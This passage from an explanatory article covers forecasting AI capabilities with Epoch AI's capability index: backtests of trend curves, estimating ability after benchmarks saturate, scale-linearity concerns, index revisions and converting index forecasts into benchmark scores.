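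*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* warns that it probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models do well on them yet and most scores lie on the flat lower end of the curve. With a slope of 0.2, overestimating the difficulty by 5 index points makes every predicted score one logit too low.

### Epoch AI's backtest of ability trends

In April 2026, Epoch AI backtested eight curves on four measures of ability:

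- the ECI
- the logarithm of METR's time horizon
- an index built from several mathematics benchmarks
- an index built from rescaled scores on WeirdML V2

None of these measures has a fixed maximum, so forecast errors don't shrink automatically as models improve.

The slowest-growing curve was a single straight line, and the fastest was a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. Another candidate used one straight line for reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) and another for all other models. The rest included a line that could bend once, a quadratic and an exponential.

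The backtest used expanding windows, adding one observation at a time. The first cutoff for the ECI was June 2024. The main error measure was the RMSE over the six months after each cutoff, a horizon Epoch AI chose in advance.

Separate lines for reasoning models and other models had the lowest error on three of the four measures. Reasoning models started with a jump in ability and then improved about two to three times as fast as other models. On WeirdML, a single straight line had the lowest error.

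Epoch AI tested the stability of these rankings by dropping single observations, or blocks of them, and checking whether a different curve ranked first. Several other accelerating curves also did well, so the backtest is stronger evidence for an acceleration than for any particular growth rate.

The WeirdML result could mean the acceleration was uneven. That benchmark gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that recent training hasn't focused on. The other three measures concentrate on mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers. But WeirdML had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test might have missed a real change.

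The winning method also benefited from hindsight. A forecaster in June 2024 had no reason to fit a separate line for reasoning models.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* makes a forecast without that hindsight by fitting a straight line to frontier abilities up to September 2024. The line slightly underestimated frontier abilities over the following year, when every model that advanced the frontier was a reasoning model. The paper deliberately uses this cutoff because it is close to a worst case for the method.

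### Measuring ability after saturation

If no harder benchmark is available, the way models solve easy problems may still show how capable they are. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested this in October on science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity.

The researchers grouped models by half-year of release. To predict the abilities of one group, they used the previous group as reference models. A question counted as saturated if the three strongest reference models all answered it correctly. The researchers estimated the abilities to be predicted by fitting a sigmoid model to individual questions that were not saturated. The prediction methods received only transcripts of correct answers to saturated questions, so they could not infer ability from the number of correct answers.

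In the best method, a language model read two correct transcripts and judged which came from the more capable model. Comparisons between reference models showed how these judgments related to known differences in ability. A new model's place on the scale then came from comparing it with the reference models.

Across 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, this method had a mean squared error of 0.26, compared with 1.37 for the baseline. Squaring exaggerates this 5.3-fold reduction. The root mean squared error, which is in units of ability, fell from 1.17 to 0.51, a factor of 2.3. Three other methods, which used text features, numerical representations of the text or ratings of single transcripts, had errors between 0.86 and 1.01.

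The baseline gave every new model the average ability of the references. Models usually improve from one half-year to the next, so a baseline that added the typical gain would have been harder to beat.

The improvement also shrank when the researchers required more models to solve a question before calling it saturated. The table shows the squared error of the transcript comparisons divided by that of the baseline, so a value below 1 means the comparisons had less error than the baseline.

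| Models that must solve the question | Science | Mathematics | Coding | Cybersecurity | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 strongest references | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 6 strongest references | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| 8 strongest references | 1.20 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.65 |
| All references and new models | 1.18 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.49 |

Across all four subjects, the 5.3-fold reduction shrinks to about 1.5-fold with eight references and twofold under the strictest rule. With only three references, weaker models still fail some of the supposedly saturated questions. A stricter rule removes those questions, which may be the ones where strong and weak solutions look most different. It also changes the target by moving them into the set that measures ability.

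The strictest rule comes closest to a benchmark that every model has mastered. The method still worked well under this rule for coding and cybersecurity, where models leave long records of their actions. In science, it did slightly worse than the baseline, although the 95 percent interval ran from 0.51 to 2.41.

A bigger problem is that transcript comparisons can fail when a new kind of model breaks the trend. In an earlier test, judges from late 2024 underestimated the mathematical ability of the first reasoning models by 2.1 to 3.0 units. The mean squared error was 6.20 for those five models and 0.24 for three non-reasoning models from the same period. Hiding the reasoning text reduced the error for the reasoning models only to 3.37.

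### Do equal index points mean equal progress?

The main objection to an ability scale is that its units depend on the statistical model used to build it. Epoch AI assumes a logistic curve, but a normal curve often fits benchmark scores about as well. The table shows the gap between the two scores in each of two pairs, measured in each curve's own units.

| Rise in score | Logistic curve | Normal curve |
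|---|---|---|
| 50% to 95% | 2.94 | 1.64 |
| 95% to 99.9% | 3.96 | 1.45 |

The second rise is larger than the first on the logistic scale but smaller on the normal scale. The scores alone don't show which scale is right, so a claim that progress has sped up may depend partly on the choice of curve.

Changes in the benchmarks can have a similar effect. Benchmarks released since 2024 have steeper slopes on average and focus more on reasoning, and they arrived at about the same time as reasoning models. If the fitted slopes don't fully correct for this, steady progress could look like an acceleration. The straight trend on WeirdML, a single benchmark, is also consistent with this explanation.

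Epoch AI treats the scale as linear in theory, so a 10-point rise should be equally impressive anywhere on it, but it doesn't expect other quantities to be linear in index points. When the index launched, for example, a 5-point gain roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon.

That relationship provides an outside check. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, ability explained 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62 percent for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data. But METR also fits a logistic curve to task results, and its tests also changed as models improved, so the two measures may share some distortions.

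A capability scale is useful for forecasting if it makes later scores easier to predict, even if equal steps on the scale don't represent equal differences in intelligence. A backtest can check this by converting forecasts on the scale back into benchmark scores.

### One number for several skills

Models also have different strengths. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its overall ability predicted, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which tests how well a model can work out where a picture was taken. Overall ability still predicted scores fairly well, explaining 81 percent of the variation on average on benchmarks with more than 40 scores.

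One extension of the index replaced the single ability with four and predicted left-out scores much better. However, it also included human test-takers, whose strengths differ greatly from those of AI models. It had only 6 percent of the possible scores and needed extra assumptions about which humans and models should be better than others. Even with those assumptions, four of its ten runs placed some human groups and older models differently from the other six, so data this sparse may not be enough to determine four abilities.

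As a compromise, Epoch AI publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity alongside the general one. A forecaster interested in one of these fields can use its index if enough of the field's benchmarks are still unsaturated.

### When later data change past scores

Epoch AI fits all models and benchmarks together, so a new result can shift an old model's index value. Changes in method can do the same. According to Epoch AI's *Alexander Barry*, a profile of the researcher who leads work on the index, Epoch AI moved to a Bayesian model in November 2026.

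Revisions to the index can reverse the sign of a forecast error. Suppose the leading model has an index of 154 and a forecaster predicts that the record will reach 165, a gain of 11. A year later, a new fit puts the old leader at 156 and the new leader at 166. The forecast looks 1 point too low, but the actual gain was 10, so the forecaster overestimated progress by 1 point.

The tester should save the version of the index available at the forecast origin, then compare the forecast and actual gains using a single later version. A strict backtest would also refit the index at every origin, using only the scores available then. Epoch AI's April report describes refitting the trend curves at each cutoff but takes the ECI values from its archive, so later scores may have influenced the earlier values.

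### Converting an index forecast into a benchmark score

To forecast a benchmark score, the tester puts the forecast ability into the benchmark's curve and restores its floor and ceiling:

score = floor + (ceiling − floor) / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

Quantiles of an index forecast convert directly to quantiles of the benchmark score. Suppose a forecaster's median forecast for the index is 170, with an 80 percent interval from 165 to 175. On the toy model's curve for FrontierMath Tier 4, the median score is 84.8 percent and the interval runs from 66.7 to 93.9 percent. This interval covers only the uncertainty about ability. The full interval should be wider because actual scores scatter around the curve, and the curve's difficulty and slope are estimates.

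One forecaster predicted an index of 169 for the end of 2026, which implied a score of about 85 percent on FrontierMath's first three tiers. The forecaster lowered this to about 80 percent because they expected progress to slow as the benchmark approached saturation. But the sigmoid that converts the index to a score already includes that slowdown, so the adjustment makes sense only if something else, such as faulty questions, holds scores down further.

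Forecasts of frontier scores need a different adjustment. The curve gives the expected score of a model with a given general ability, but the model that holds a benchmark's record may be better at that benchmark than its general ability predicts. A forecast based on the highest index value will therefore tend to be too low. Using only data from before the forecast origin, the tester can measure how far past records were above the curve, in logits, and add the average gap to the forecast.

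*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* suggests that the index may be especially useful for forecasting benchmarks with few scores. If specialised skills matter a lot, extrapolating the benchmark's scores directly may work better. A backtest can compare the two approaches on the same dates and benchmarks.

The tester should report the error in both index points and percentage points. On the toy model's curve, an index forecast that is 3 points too high makes the score forecast 15 percentage points too high if the actual score is 50 percent, but only about 2 percentage points too high if the actual score is 95 percent.
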